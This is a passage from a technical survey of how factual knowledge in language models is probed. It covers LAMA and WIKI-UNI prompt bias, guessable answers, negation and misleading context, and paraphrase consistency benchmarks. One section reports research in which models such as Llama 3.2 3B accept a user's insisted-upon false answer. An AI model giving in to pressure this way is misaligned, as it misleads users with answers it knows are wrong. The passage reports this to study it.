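In LAMA, the five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its facts on average. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built WIKI-UNI, a dataset without this imbalance. They kept LAMA's 41 relations, sampled 50,000 facts for each from Wikidata and grouped the facts by answer. They then discarded every answer whose group was smaller than the median and cut the larger groups down to the median size. If the median birthplace had 20 people, for example, Paris would keep 20 and a village with three would be removed. The resulting dataset has about 70,000 facts, and every answer within a relation is equally common.

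With LAMA's hand-written prompts, BERT-large's precision fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI, but the answers it gave hardly changed:

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Facts for which BERT gave one of its five favourite answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Precision | 30.4% | 16.5% |

Cao and colleagues also counted how often BERT gave each answer on the two datasets. The two sets of counts had a correlation above 0.8 for more than half of the relations, whether the prompts were hand-written, mined or from AutoPrompt. The score of RoBERTa-large, a later variant of BERT, fell from 23.65% to 13.59%.

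Always giving the most common answer scores only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, so most of BERT's 16.47% must depend on the subject. Cao and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that LAMA scores mainly measure how well a prompt's favoured answers fit the dataset. BERT may also score lower on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA because fewer of the WIKI-UNI facts appeared in its training data. LAMA's facts come from T-REx, a collection that pairs Wikidata facts with sentences expressing them, while WIKI-UNI samples Wikidata directly.

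### Removing the subject

Cao and colleagues next tested the prompts without any subject. They gave BERT "___ was born in ___" and recorded its probabilities for the second gap, which they called the prompt-only distribution. In more than half of the relations, this distribution correlated above 0.6 with BERT's answers on WIKI-UNI when the prompt included the subject. They describe BERT's behaviour as "guided guessing", in which the prompt determines the likely answers and the subject has a moderate influence.

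These correlations compare totals for a whole relation. If BERT swapped the birthplaces of two people, the totals would stay the same, so the correlations reveal little about individual facts. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) tested individual facts by correlating the rank of the correct answer with and without the subject in the prompt. The correlation was 0.26 for hand-written prompts, 0.38 for AutoPrompt and 0.43 for P-tuning, another search method. By this measure, the prompt influences BERT's answers less than the totals suggest, but prompts found by search influence them more than hand-written ones.

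To find out why some prompts score higher, Cao and colleagues measured how far each prompt-only distribution was from the answers in LAMA. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions *P* and *Q* is

KL(*P*, *Q*) = sum over all answers *y* of *P*(*y*) × log [*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)]

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose that half of the people in a dataset work in London and half in Paris (*P*), and that a prompt without a subject gives London 90% and Paris 10% (*Q*). With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the prompt gives London 99% and Paris 1%, the divergence is about 1.61. It grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero for an answer that is common in *P*.

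| Prompts | Precision on LAMA | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 30.36% | 12.27 |
| Mined | 39.49% | 10.40 |
| AutoPrompt | 40.36% | 10.27 |

The smaller the divergence, the higher the score. Three averages are weak evidence, but some individual prompts show the same pattern much more clearly. For the relation "work location", the hand-written prompt "*x* used to work in *y*" scored 11.01% with a divergence of 19.07, while the mined prompt "*x* was born in *y*" scored 40.25% with a divergence of 2.21. The mined prompt is about a different fact, but it scores well because the cities that BERT tends to predict as birthplaces are also common workplaces in LAMA, and perhaps because many people work where they were born.

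Some of this difference arises because the hand-written prompt doesn't specify the type of answer. "Used to work in" can be followed by "advertising" or "television" as well as by a city. When Cao and colleagues put ten example facts before the prompt, the share of answers that were cities rose by 71 percentage points and precision rose by 26. Without the examples, therefore, most answers had not been cities, which also increases the divergence. A low divergence can mean that a prompt favours LAMA's common answers, or only that it elicits the right type of answer.

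In the same experiment, adding ten examples to the prompt raised BERT-large's precision over all relations from 30.36% to 36.23%. But among candidates of the right type, the correct answer's rank rose for 33% of facts, fell for 31% and stayed the same for 35%. The examples therefore helped BERT mainly to give the right type of answer, such as a city, and did little to help it choose the correct one.

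*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates the two explanations by letting the model choose only among answers of the right type. Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the prompt's influence. They computed BERT's final hidden state at the gap with and without the subject, subtracted the second vector from the first, and passed the difference to the output step. The table gives BERT-base's results in per cent. The first column of numbers is the score from always giving the answer the prompt alone makes most likely.

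| Prompts | Prompt alone, LAMA | LAMA | LAMA after subtraction | WIKI-UNI | WIKI-UNI after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 5.2 | 37.1 | 32.4 | 20.0 | 24.2 |
| LPAQA | 6.4 | 38.1 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 13.5 | 43.9 | 33.4 | 20.6 | 24.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 16.5 | 49.7 | 34.1 | 23.1 | 25.7 |

Once the type of answer is fixed, the LPAQA prompts beat the hand-written ones by one point on LAMA and not at all on WIKI-UNI. This agrees with the earlier finding that the LPAQA prompts helped mainly by repairing a few templates that elicited the wrong type of word. AutoPrompt's large lead on LAMA almost disappears on WIKI-UNI, while OptiPrompt still leads there by about three points, or one and a half after the subtraction.

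The subtraction raises every score on WIKI-UNI, so a prompt's bias towards some answers can also hide facts the model knows. Without a subject, BERT-base completes "is affiliated with the ___ religion" with "Christian" at a probability of about 90%, and it gives the same answer for Albanians. After the subtraction it answers "Muslim". On LAMA the method may overcorrect, because it penalises common answers even when BERT has some information supporting them. Neither 32.4% nor 37.1% is therefore an exact count of known facts.

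### Searching for prompts on a model with random parameters

OptiPrompt has more room to store answers than a prompt made of words. In its simplest form, Zhong and colleagues put five adjustable vectors between the subject and the gap. Each has 768 numbers, so the search can adjust 3,840 numbers per relation to fit about 800 training facts. It cannot distinguish a prompt that helps BERT recall an answer from one that has learned which answers are common. None of the test facts appear in the training data, but Zhong and colleagues showed that the training data still help to predict them. A program that always gives the most common training answer for each relation gets 17.3% of LAMA right. A naive Bayes classifier, which also uses the words in the subject's name, gets 24.6%. It scores a possible answer *o* for a name with words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ as

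P(*o*) × P(*o* | *w*₁) × … × P(*o* | *w*ₙ)

where training counts supply all the probabilities. The classifier learns, for instance, that organisations with "football" in their name usually belong to FIFA. It reaches 62% on manufacturers, where it can pick up that the maker of the BMW M Coupe is BMW. No language model takes part in either calculation.

Zhong and colleagues then ran OptiPrompt on a copy of BERT-base with random parameters. This model contains no facts, so any correct answer must come from the search. On a slightly reduced version of LAMA, OptiPrompt scored 19.9% with the random model, compared with 50.8% with the trained one. Nearly all the random model's correct answers came from prompts that made it produce the relation's most common answer.

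AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random model, but Zhong and colleagues suspected that its search was harder on that model. On the trained model, its prompts do exploit common answers. In six relations, they produce the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. One of these prompts, for the position a person holds, contains "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", and BERT completes it with "bishop" for every person in LAMA. LPAQA's prompts have a milder form of this problem. Changing "has the position of" to "has the position of a" raised the share of people whom BERT called bishops from 9.5% to 50.9%. The correct share was 27.3%.

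BERT may know some of the facts that the search can guess, so subtracting the random model's 19.9% from 50.8% would not give the number of retrieved facts. Zhong and colleagues instead divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact counts as easy if the naive Bayes classifier predicts it, or if a BERT with random parameters or random input vectors does so after training on the same data. All other facts count as hard.

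| Facts | Hand-written | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All (34,039) | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt scores 27 points higher than the hand-written prompts on easy facts and 2 points higher on hard ones. For facts about which instrument a musician plays, it raised the overall score from 7.6% to 23.1% but lowered accuracy on the hard facts from 7.5% to 0.8%, because its prompt produces "piano" for almost everyone.

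OptiPrompt's gain of 9 points on hard facts is better evidence of retrieval. If only correct answers on hard facts are counted, the hand-written prompts score about 15% on LAMA as a whole and OptiPrompt about 21%, a difference of 6 points instead of 17. These scores leave out easy facts that BERT knows. They may also include some guesses because, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, other patterns in the training data could predict some of the hard facts.

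### Answers that the name gives away

A model can also guess an answer from the subject's name, without help from the prompt. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT-base for the native language of five French-speaking actors. It answered French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. The first answer would count as knowledge on LAMA, though all five seem to be guesses based on the actors' names.

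Poerner and colleagues removed such questions with two filters and called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". One filter deletes facts whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as the maker of the Apple Watch. It removes 12% of all the facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. The other filter applies to questions about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth and death. It uses BERT to predict the language, city or country where each part of the person's name is common, and deletes the fact if the correct answer is among BERT's top three predictions. It removes 58% of the facts about native language.

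BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. Most of this drop probably came from losing helpful names. The filters might also have removed better-known facts, since BERT could have learned that Jean Marais spoke French as well as associating his name with French. But Poerner and colleagues also tested a model that replaced each name with a vector learned from Wikipedia's text and links. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, so the deleted questions were not much easier for a model that couldn't use the names' spelling.

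The searched prompts still outperform the hand-written ones on LAMA-UHN. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison on BERT-base, the hand-written prompts scored 21.8%, LPAQA 28.7%, AutoPrompt 31.3% and OptiPrompt 38.4%. Jiang and colleagues had found the same for their ensembles and took it as evidence that the prompts retrieve facts that BERT cannot infer from names. The result is evidence against names as the source of the gains, but the gains could still come from common answers. Always giving the most frequent answer scores 23.8% on LAMA-UHN, more than the hand-written prompts. When Xu and colleagues restricted the type of answer and subtracted the prompt's influence, LPAQA scored 21.2%, below the hand-written prompts' 22.5%.

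Prompt weights transfer between models, but Zhong and colleagues' results on randomly initialized models make this weaker evidence that prompts retrieve answers rather than supply them. OptiPrompt scored 19.9% on a random BERT-base, 19.3% on BERT-large and 19.6% on RoBERTa-large. A search can therefore learn nearly the same from the training facts with all three models, so we would expect prompts that exploit those facts to transfer too.

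### Negation and misleading words

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into LAMA's prompts and checked whether the answers changed. BERT-large completes both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". It gave the same top answer to the original and the negated prompt for 45% of many-to-one facts and 54% of many-to-many facts.

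This shows that a correct answer in LAMA need not mean that the model treats the completed sentence as true. BERT still needs some information about birds to connect them with flying. Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT from scratch on artificial sentences, half of them negated. It memorised about 90% of the training sentences but got only about 20% of new ones right. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled all the new ones correctly. Kassner and Schütze suspect that ordinary text contains too few negated sentences for a model to learn negation from it.

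A second experiment put a wrong answer in front of questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", it answered "talk". When the added word was a wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly, accuracy on many-to-one facts fell by 60 points, and by 41 points even with 20 neutral sentences between the word and the question. A random word caused a drop of 22 points. For birthplaces in Google-RE, adding a highly ranked wrong answer made BERT miss 99.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. BERT had produced all these facts without the added word, so the probe's errors are false negatives. If the added word had been the right answer, the same copying would have produced false positives.

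Newer models are also affected by words in the prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models and found that any word in the preceding text becomes more likely as an answer, even a random one such as "Promotion". The word's probability typically rises 10- to 100-fold, but it usually starts between 0.001% and 0.1%, so it often stays well below the correct answer's. False statements have a larger effect than true ones. Related text can also help a model answer correctly. Llama-3.1-8B's top completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" include "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia, it favours "Spanish". *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the same effect for whole sentences.

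### Guessing in newer models

Xu and colleagues repeated their tests on Llama 2 7B, a left-to-right model from 2023. With hand-written prompts, it scored 51.9% on LAMA and 27.5% on WIKI-UNI. Subtracting the prompt's influence changed these scores to 48.4% and 31.9%. Llama 2 recalls far more than BERT, but the prompt still affects some of its answers. The subtraction narrowed the gap between the two datasets only from 24.4 to 16.5 points, which makes it more likely that WIKI-UNI's facts are harder. LPAQA's prompts did slightly worse than the hand-written ones on both datasets.

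Models also still guess answers from names. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts, all of which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on cues such as names, and that 365 of the facts were too obscure for the model to have memorised.

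Saynova and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models prompts about invented people, whom the models can't have learned about. The models often gave the same answer to at least five rewordings of a prompt, so a stable answer can still be a guess. For Llama 2 13B, they collected more than 9,000 of these stable answers that fitted a cue in the name or the prompt. They used strict filters to find clean examples of each behaviour, so we can't use these numbers to estimate what share of all answers are guesses.

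Some recent benchmarks try to exclude guessable facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) avoids yes-or-no questions for this reason. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) automatically selected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia whose answers should be hard to guess. They gave each model the article's text up to the answer, or the same text ending in a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 reproduced 95 to 98% of the facts. The context, about a hundred words, may still contain clues, but a preference for common answers could hardly produce such a score on these facts. For the strongest models, the larger problem is that other prompts fail to elicit facts that these do.

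### When prompt accuracy is a lower bound

A lower bound requires fewer lucky guesses than missed facts. Nobody can count the missed facts directly, so the tester has to keep the guesses close to zero or estimate them and take them out. That requires the following:

- The prompt asks for the relation under test. "*x* was born in *y*" gives no bound on how many workplaces BERT knows, however well it scores.
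- The prompt contains no information about the answers that came from other facts. A hand-written prompt usually meets this condition. For a searched prompt, the tester has to run the same search on a model with random parameters and set aside the facts that it gets right.
- The answer depends on the subject. If the prompt alone already makes "bishop" the most likely answer, a correct "bishop" is not evidence of a known fact.
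- The subject's name does not reveal the answer, and an invented subject with a similar name does not lead to the same one.
- The correct answer does not appear earlier in the prompt, including in any examples.

*Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (2023) measures how much the answer depends on the subject and the relation. It divides the probability of the correct answer given both by its probability when the subject is missing, then by its probability when the relation is missing, and takes the geometric mean of the two ratios. If "Florence" has a probability of 30% when the prompt names Dante and 3% when it names nobody, the ratio for the subject is 10. A ratio near 1 means that the subject contributed almost nothing. A high ratio doesn't rule out that the model guessed from the name, because removing the subject also removes the name.

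Multiple-choice tests also need a comparison with chance. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that small models that almost never name a book's author still prefer the right name to a random one at least 50% of the time. Guessing would also give 50%, so only scores clearly above that are evidence of stored facts, and even those could reflect a preference for better-known names.

Any bound also applies only to the facts tested. Llama 2 7B scores 51.9% on LAMA and 27.5% on WIKI-UNI with the same relations and prompts, and neither figure estimates the share of all Wikidata facts that the model knows.

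## What changes when the same fact is asked in different ways

A model may recall where Dante was born when the prompt is "Dante was born in" but fail when it is "Dante is originally from". A researcher who tries only one of these prompts will reach a misleading conclusion about whether the model knows the fact. Jiang and colleagues found that changing one preposition can alter many of BERT's answers. Later researchers asked about each fact in several wordings and measured how often the answers agreed.

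### Measuring agreement

With *n* wordings of a question, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of wordings. Paraphrase consistency is the share of these pairs for which the model gives the same answer:

consistency = (number of pairs with the same answer) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, averaged this score over the facts in each relation and then over relations, as is usual.

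Suppose that a model completes four prompts about Dante like this:

| Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| Dante was born in | Florence |
| Dante's birthplace is | Florence |
| Dante is originally from | Venice |
| The city where Dante was born is called | Florence |

The four prompts form six pairs, and the answers match in three of them, so consistency is 50% even though three of the four answers are right. With eight wordings, one answer that differs from the rest lowers consistency to 75%, and two that differ from the rest and from each other lower it to 54%.

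A model can also be consistent and wrong. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, give examples of BERT-large's answers to three wordings of the same question:

| Question | Answers | Consistency | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Wales | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Maker of Yahoo! Messenger | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 100% | 0 of 3 |
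| Maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 33% | 1 of 3 |
| Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | 0% | 1 of 3 |

A model can be consistent but often wrong across a whole language, as in the Yahoo! Messenger example. Fierro and Søgaard tested mBERT, a version of BERT trained on 104 languages, with prompts in 46 of them. It was almost as consistent in Japanese (52%) as in English (53%), but much less accurate (15% versus 35%). Part of its consistency in Japanese came from repeating the same common word. For this reason, researchers usually also report the share of facts that a model gets right in every wording.

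A model's accuracy can stay the same across wordings even when its answers change. If a model gets 50 out of 100 questions right in one wording and the other 50 right in another, its accuracy is 50% both times, but it answers no question correctly in both wordings.

### ParaRel

Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, the dataset behind most of the later work on consistency. They started with LAMA's template for each relation and added prompts from Jiang and colleagues that correctly paraphrased it. They found more templates by searching Wikipedia for sentences that mention a known subject and object, and wrote others themselves. Two other experts checked all the templates. ParaRel has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 for each. Graduate students who judged a sample of 156 paraphrases agreed with the researchers on 95.5% of them.

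Elazar and colleagues measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer, which excludes relations such as "shares a border with". They also let the models choose only among answers that occur in the relation, so a model couldn't complete "Homeland premiered on" with "television" instead of the name of a network. This restriction makes the test easier, but the models still did poorly. The table gives their scores in per cent, with accuracy measured on LAMA's original templates.

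| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Correct in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 |

BERT-large scores 29.5% if it must get a fact right in every wording, 48.1% if only LAMA's wording counts, and 65.7% if any one wording is enough. The highest figure may include many lucky guesses, like Jiang and colleagues' oracle score. The lowest is too strict, since a single clumsy template is enough to disqualify a fact.

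Consistency varied widely between relations. BERT-large was 92% consistent on capitals and 44% consistent on who owns a company or product. It was also more consistent on facts it got right in at least one wording (65.2%) than on facts it never got right (48.1%). Inconsistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing, because BERT often repeated its wrong answers too.

### Training a model to be consistent

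Elazar and colleagues also tried to make BERT-base more consistent by training it further. For each pair of wordings *n* and *m*, they compared the probabilities *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₘ that BERT assigned to the possible answers. The training penalised any difference between the two, measured with the KL divergence in both directions:

penalty = sum over all pairs of [KL(*Q*ₙ, *Q*ₘ) + KL(*Q*ₘ, *Q*ₙ)]

At the same time, they continued BERT's ordinary word-filling training on sentences made from the templates. They trained the model on three relations and tested it on 25 others.

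| Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Correct in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Penalty and word-filling | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Word-filling only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Penalty only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

The full method raised consistency by 5.8 points, but training on word-filling alone produced almost half of that gain. BERT trained with the penalty alone became much more consistent but lost most of its accuracy, because a model can satisfy the penalty by giving similar answers to everything. The full method's gains must come mainly from steadier answers rather than new facts, since the test covered relations absent from the training. On reworded questions from SQuAD, a reading test, the retrained model did no better than the original.

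### Larger models and models that look things up

Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form...*, tested newer models on a cleaned-up version of ParaRel. They removed facts for which the data gave two conflicting answers, such as Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD. They compared LLaMA models of different sizes with Atlas, a small model that answers each question using 20 passages it retrieves from Wikipedia.

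| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Correct in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| LLaMA 7B | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA 65B | 75% | 71% | 43% |
| Atlas-base without retrieval | 41% | 60% | 24% |
| Atlas-base with retrieval | 80% | 74% | 42% |

Making LLaMA nine times larger raised its consistency by only 4 points. Retrieval raised Atlas's consistency by 14 points, although Hagström and colleagues point out that Atlas wasn't trained to work without it. With only 330 million parameters, Atlas was slightly more consistent than the largest LLaMA. Retrieval is therefore a good way to get more consistent answers, but it doesn't help researchers find out what a model has stored, because the answers come largely from the retrieved passages.

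### Stable averages and unstable answers

ParaRel's templates are short sentences with a gap, whereas current models mostly answer full questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Llama and Qwen families, on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers kept only those that both a language model and a separate classifier judged equivalent to the original. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these judgements in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The models always chose their most likely next token, so random sampling could not explain any differences in their answers.

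SimpleQA, one of the four benchmarks, consists of short, difficult factual questions. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of them correctly in the original wording and 37.4% on average across the paraphrases, but it answered only 25.0% correctly in every wording. Faghih and colleagues also compared its original answer to each question with its most common result across the paraphrases, and found that losses and gains were almost equal. Of the questions it first got right, 11.3% became wrong, which is 4.3% of all questions. Of those it first got wrong, 7.2% became right, which is 4.4% of all questions.

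Some of these changes involve facts that the model can't recall. Faghih and colleagues sorted replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. On SimpleQA, the replies of the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed category on 21.8% of the questions, but it got only about 1% right. Nearly all of the changes must therefore have been between a wrong answer and no answer, so they show how wording affects whether the model guesses.

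Averaged over the four benchmarks, the larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than the smaller ones, and the same had been true of BERT and LLaMA. Letting the models reason at length before answering also improved consistency on average, but not on SimpleQA, where it raised the share of questions on which Qwen3-32B changed category from 15.0% to 20.5%.

### EpiStableBench

Two correct answers may also come from very different internal computations. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model's hidden states change when the question changes. Their benchmark, EpiStableBench, has 76,766 queries covering 4,411 facts and maths problems. They varied each question's wording, format, surrounding text and language, and tested 16 models from four families.

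Shi and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of each query, just before the answer begins. A new wording or language shifts the hidden states of many items in a similar way. Elazar and colleagues had seen something like this in BERT, whose hidden states for questions about capitals grouped mostly by template instead of by country. Shi and colleagues therefore estimated the common shift from other items and removed it, which eliminated 93 to 96% of the squared change. They then divided what remained by the typical distance between two different items of the same type. This gives a relative distance *d* and a score between 0 and 1:

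stability = 1 / (1 + *d*)

If rewording an item moves it by the typical distance to a different item, *d* is 1 and the score is 0.5. For each item, the researchers took the median of *d* over the kinds of change, then averaged that median over the last quarter of the model's layers.

| Model | Accuracy | Stability score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.4% | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1% | 0.480 |
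| OLMo-2-13B | 70.9% | 0.606 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 75.5% | 0.532 |
| Llama 3 3B | 49.9% | 0.617 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.8% | 0.666 |

In the Qwen and OLMo families, the largest model was the most accurate but less stable than the next largest. In the Llama family, stability rose with size. Larger and more accurate models are therefore not reliably more stable by this measure. Faghih and colleagues found that larger models give more consistent answers, which is compatible with this result because a hidden state can change a good deal without changing the answer. For example, Qwen2.5-7B had an average stability score of 0.407 on factual questions, so *d* averaged at least 1.46, meaning that rewording moved its hidden states further, on average, than the typical distance between two facts. Its accuracy on these questions was still 81%. The ranking of models also depends on how stability is calculated.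 When Shi and colleagues didn't divide by the typical distance, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.23 with the original.

Comparisons within one model are more informative. Shi and colleagues took the items that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly in their original form and divided them into stable and unstable ones. They set aside one kind of change to the questions at a time, computed stability from the others, and measured accuracy on the kind they had set aside. The model got 83.8% of these queries right for stable items and 66.3% for unstable ones, a difference that the original questions alone couldn't show. Stability may not cause the higher accuracy, since facts that appear often in the training data could be both more stable and easier to recall.

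### Context and combining facts

The text before a question can change the answer even when the question stays the same. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, first selected questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then insisted on a false answer until the model accepted it. From that point, the researchers asked the original question again with different parts of the conversation left in place. Llama 3.2 3B had given in on the 46 questions in this test:

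| Text before the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 16 of 46 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 of 46 |
| The original question and a neutral reply | 42 of 46 |
| Nothing | 41 of 46 |

The model's parameters did not change, so the facts were still there when it gave the wrong answer. A probe run only after the argument would have missed most of these facts. However, the effect varies between models, and the corresponding differences for Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant.

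The wording of the user's pressure also mattered. Dutta and colleagues tried twelve other ways of contradicting a model. On average, these led three models to agree with the user 13 to 29 percentage points less often than the standard wording did. Rewording the final question had a smaller effect. Right after agreeing with the user, Llama 3.2 3B answered the original question correctly in 24 of 47 cases and a paraphrase in 29 of them, a difference that could easily be chance.

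A model may also answer questions about two facts correctly but fail to use the facts together. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses descriptions that fit two similar scientists and adds one fact that rules out one of them. One description fits any leading modern physicist who also taught at a university, and the added fact is that this person did not come up with special relativity. The model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and it may choose Einstein because he is strongly associated with relativity. Separate questions test whether the model knows the relevant facts about each person.

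Across 2,925 such questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors remained even when the model had answered the separate questions correctly. Hu and colleagues conclude that some wrong answers come from failing to apply facts the model knows. They attribute this to common associations in the training data outweighing rarer ones. Their mathematical argument assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, so it cannot show that this happens inside a real model. But the errors are good evidence that a probe can wrongly report a fact as missing if its questions also require the model to compare or combine facts.

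### Three readings of an inconsistent answer

When a model's answer is marked right for one wording of a question and wrong for another, the model may lack the fact and have guessed correctly once. It may have the fact but fail to produce it in response to some wordings. Or it may have answered correctly both times, but in two different forms, only one of which the scoring method accepts.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity that others have reported comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates for each. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the options and ignore what it would write. Hua and colleagues compared this method with having a language model read the full reply and judge whether it matched the answer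 key.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the small model Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% with the usual method, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point when the judge was used. The judge also made the ranking of four open models much more stable across templates, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Variation fell by a similar amount for Llama 2, an older model, so the improvement can't be explained by newer models being less sensitive. On maths problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings that were about as stable, which shows that a good judge doesn't have to be a language model.

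Scoring also creates false inconsistencies in factual knowledge tests. Hagström and colleagues note that ParaRel's possible answers for a person's birthplace include both Glasgow and Scotland. A model that answers "Glasgow" to one wording and "Scotland" to another hasn't contradicted itself, but ParaRel counts this as a disagreement. They found overlapping answers like these in 12 of the 30 relations in their version of ParaRel. Dutta and colleagues looked at eight answers from a DeepSeek model that their strict grader had marked as failures, and three contained the right answer in a full sentence.

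Hua and colleagues' result doesn't extend to all rewording, because they changed the instructions and the format but not the question itself. For SimpleQA, they put sentences such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question" before the question. Stable average scores can also hide changes on individual questions, as they did for GPT-4.1. Human annotators read the replies to 300 of the questions and reached the same verdict under all twelve templates for only 73% of them. Faghih and colleagues did reword the questions, and they still found many changes, even though they accepted a label on the factual benchmarks only if at least three of four judge models agreed on it. Scoring explains the huge swings on some multiple-choice tests, but wording also has a real effect on individual answers.

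### Telling the readings apart

The table lists what a researcher should see under each reading.

| Check | The model lacks the fact | The wording fails to reach the fact | The scoring is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rejected answers | They are wrong | They are wrong | They are right but in another form |
| Count the wordings that work | No more than guessing would give | Clearly more than guessing would give | Most of them, after rescoring |
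| Look for a pattern in the errors | Answers vary or default to a common one | Errors cluster in certain wordings or contexts | Errors cluster in certain answer formats |
| Remove misleading text from the prompt | No lasting improvement | The right answer often returns | No change once the scoring is fixed |

Reading the rejected answers should come first, since the other checks depend on correct scoring. Interpreting the number of wordings that work then requires an estimate of how often the model would guess correctly. If it has a 10% chance of guessing right each time and its guesses are independent, it will get at least one of ten wordings right 65% of the time, but five or more only about 0.2% of the time. One success in ten is therefore very weak evidence of a stored fact, while five are strong evidence.

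Faghih and colleagues treat a single correct answer as stronger evidence of knowledge, reasoning that someone guessing the capital of France would have to choose among thousands of cities. But models do not guess evenly among cities. They favour common answers and answers that fit a name, so their guesses across different wordings of a question are often not independent. Saynova and colleagues' test with invented people showed that a model can give a stable answer by repeating the same guess. Controls for guessing are therefore still necessary when a model is consistent.

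Showing that a model lacks a fact is harder, because an untried wording might still work. Several methods aim to detect missing knowledge more directly, for example by asking the model how confident it is, checking the probability of its answer, or adding "none of the above" to the options. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, tested six such methods and found that their verdicts are unstable too. Shuffling the answer options changed the probability-based method's verdict on 25% of the questions for Mistral-7B. Some of these changes may be justified, since shuffling also changed many of the model's answers. But the methods disagreed with each other even when the prompt stayed the same. On one benchmark, the confidence method and the "none of the above" method gave the same verdict for Mistral-7B on only 7% of the questions.

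## Whether a trained classifier reads the model or learns the task itself

A classifier probe can learn the task from its training labels instead of reading something the model has computed, just as a search for better prompts can learn common answers from its training facts. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this risk in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied grammar rather than facts, but researchers have since applied their method to many other properties.

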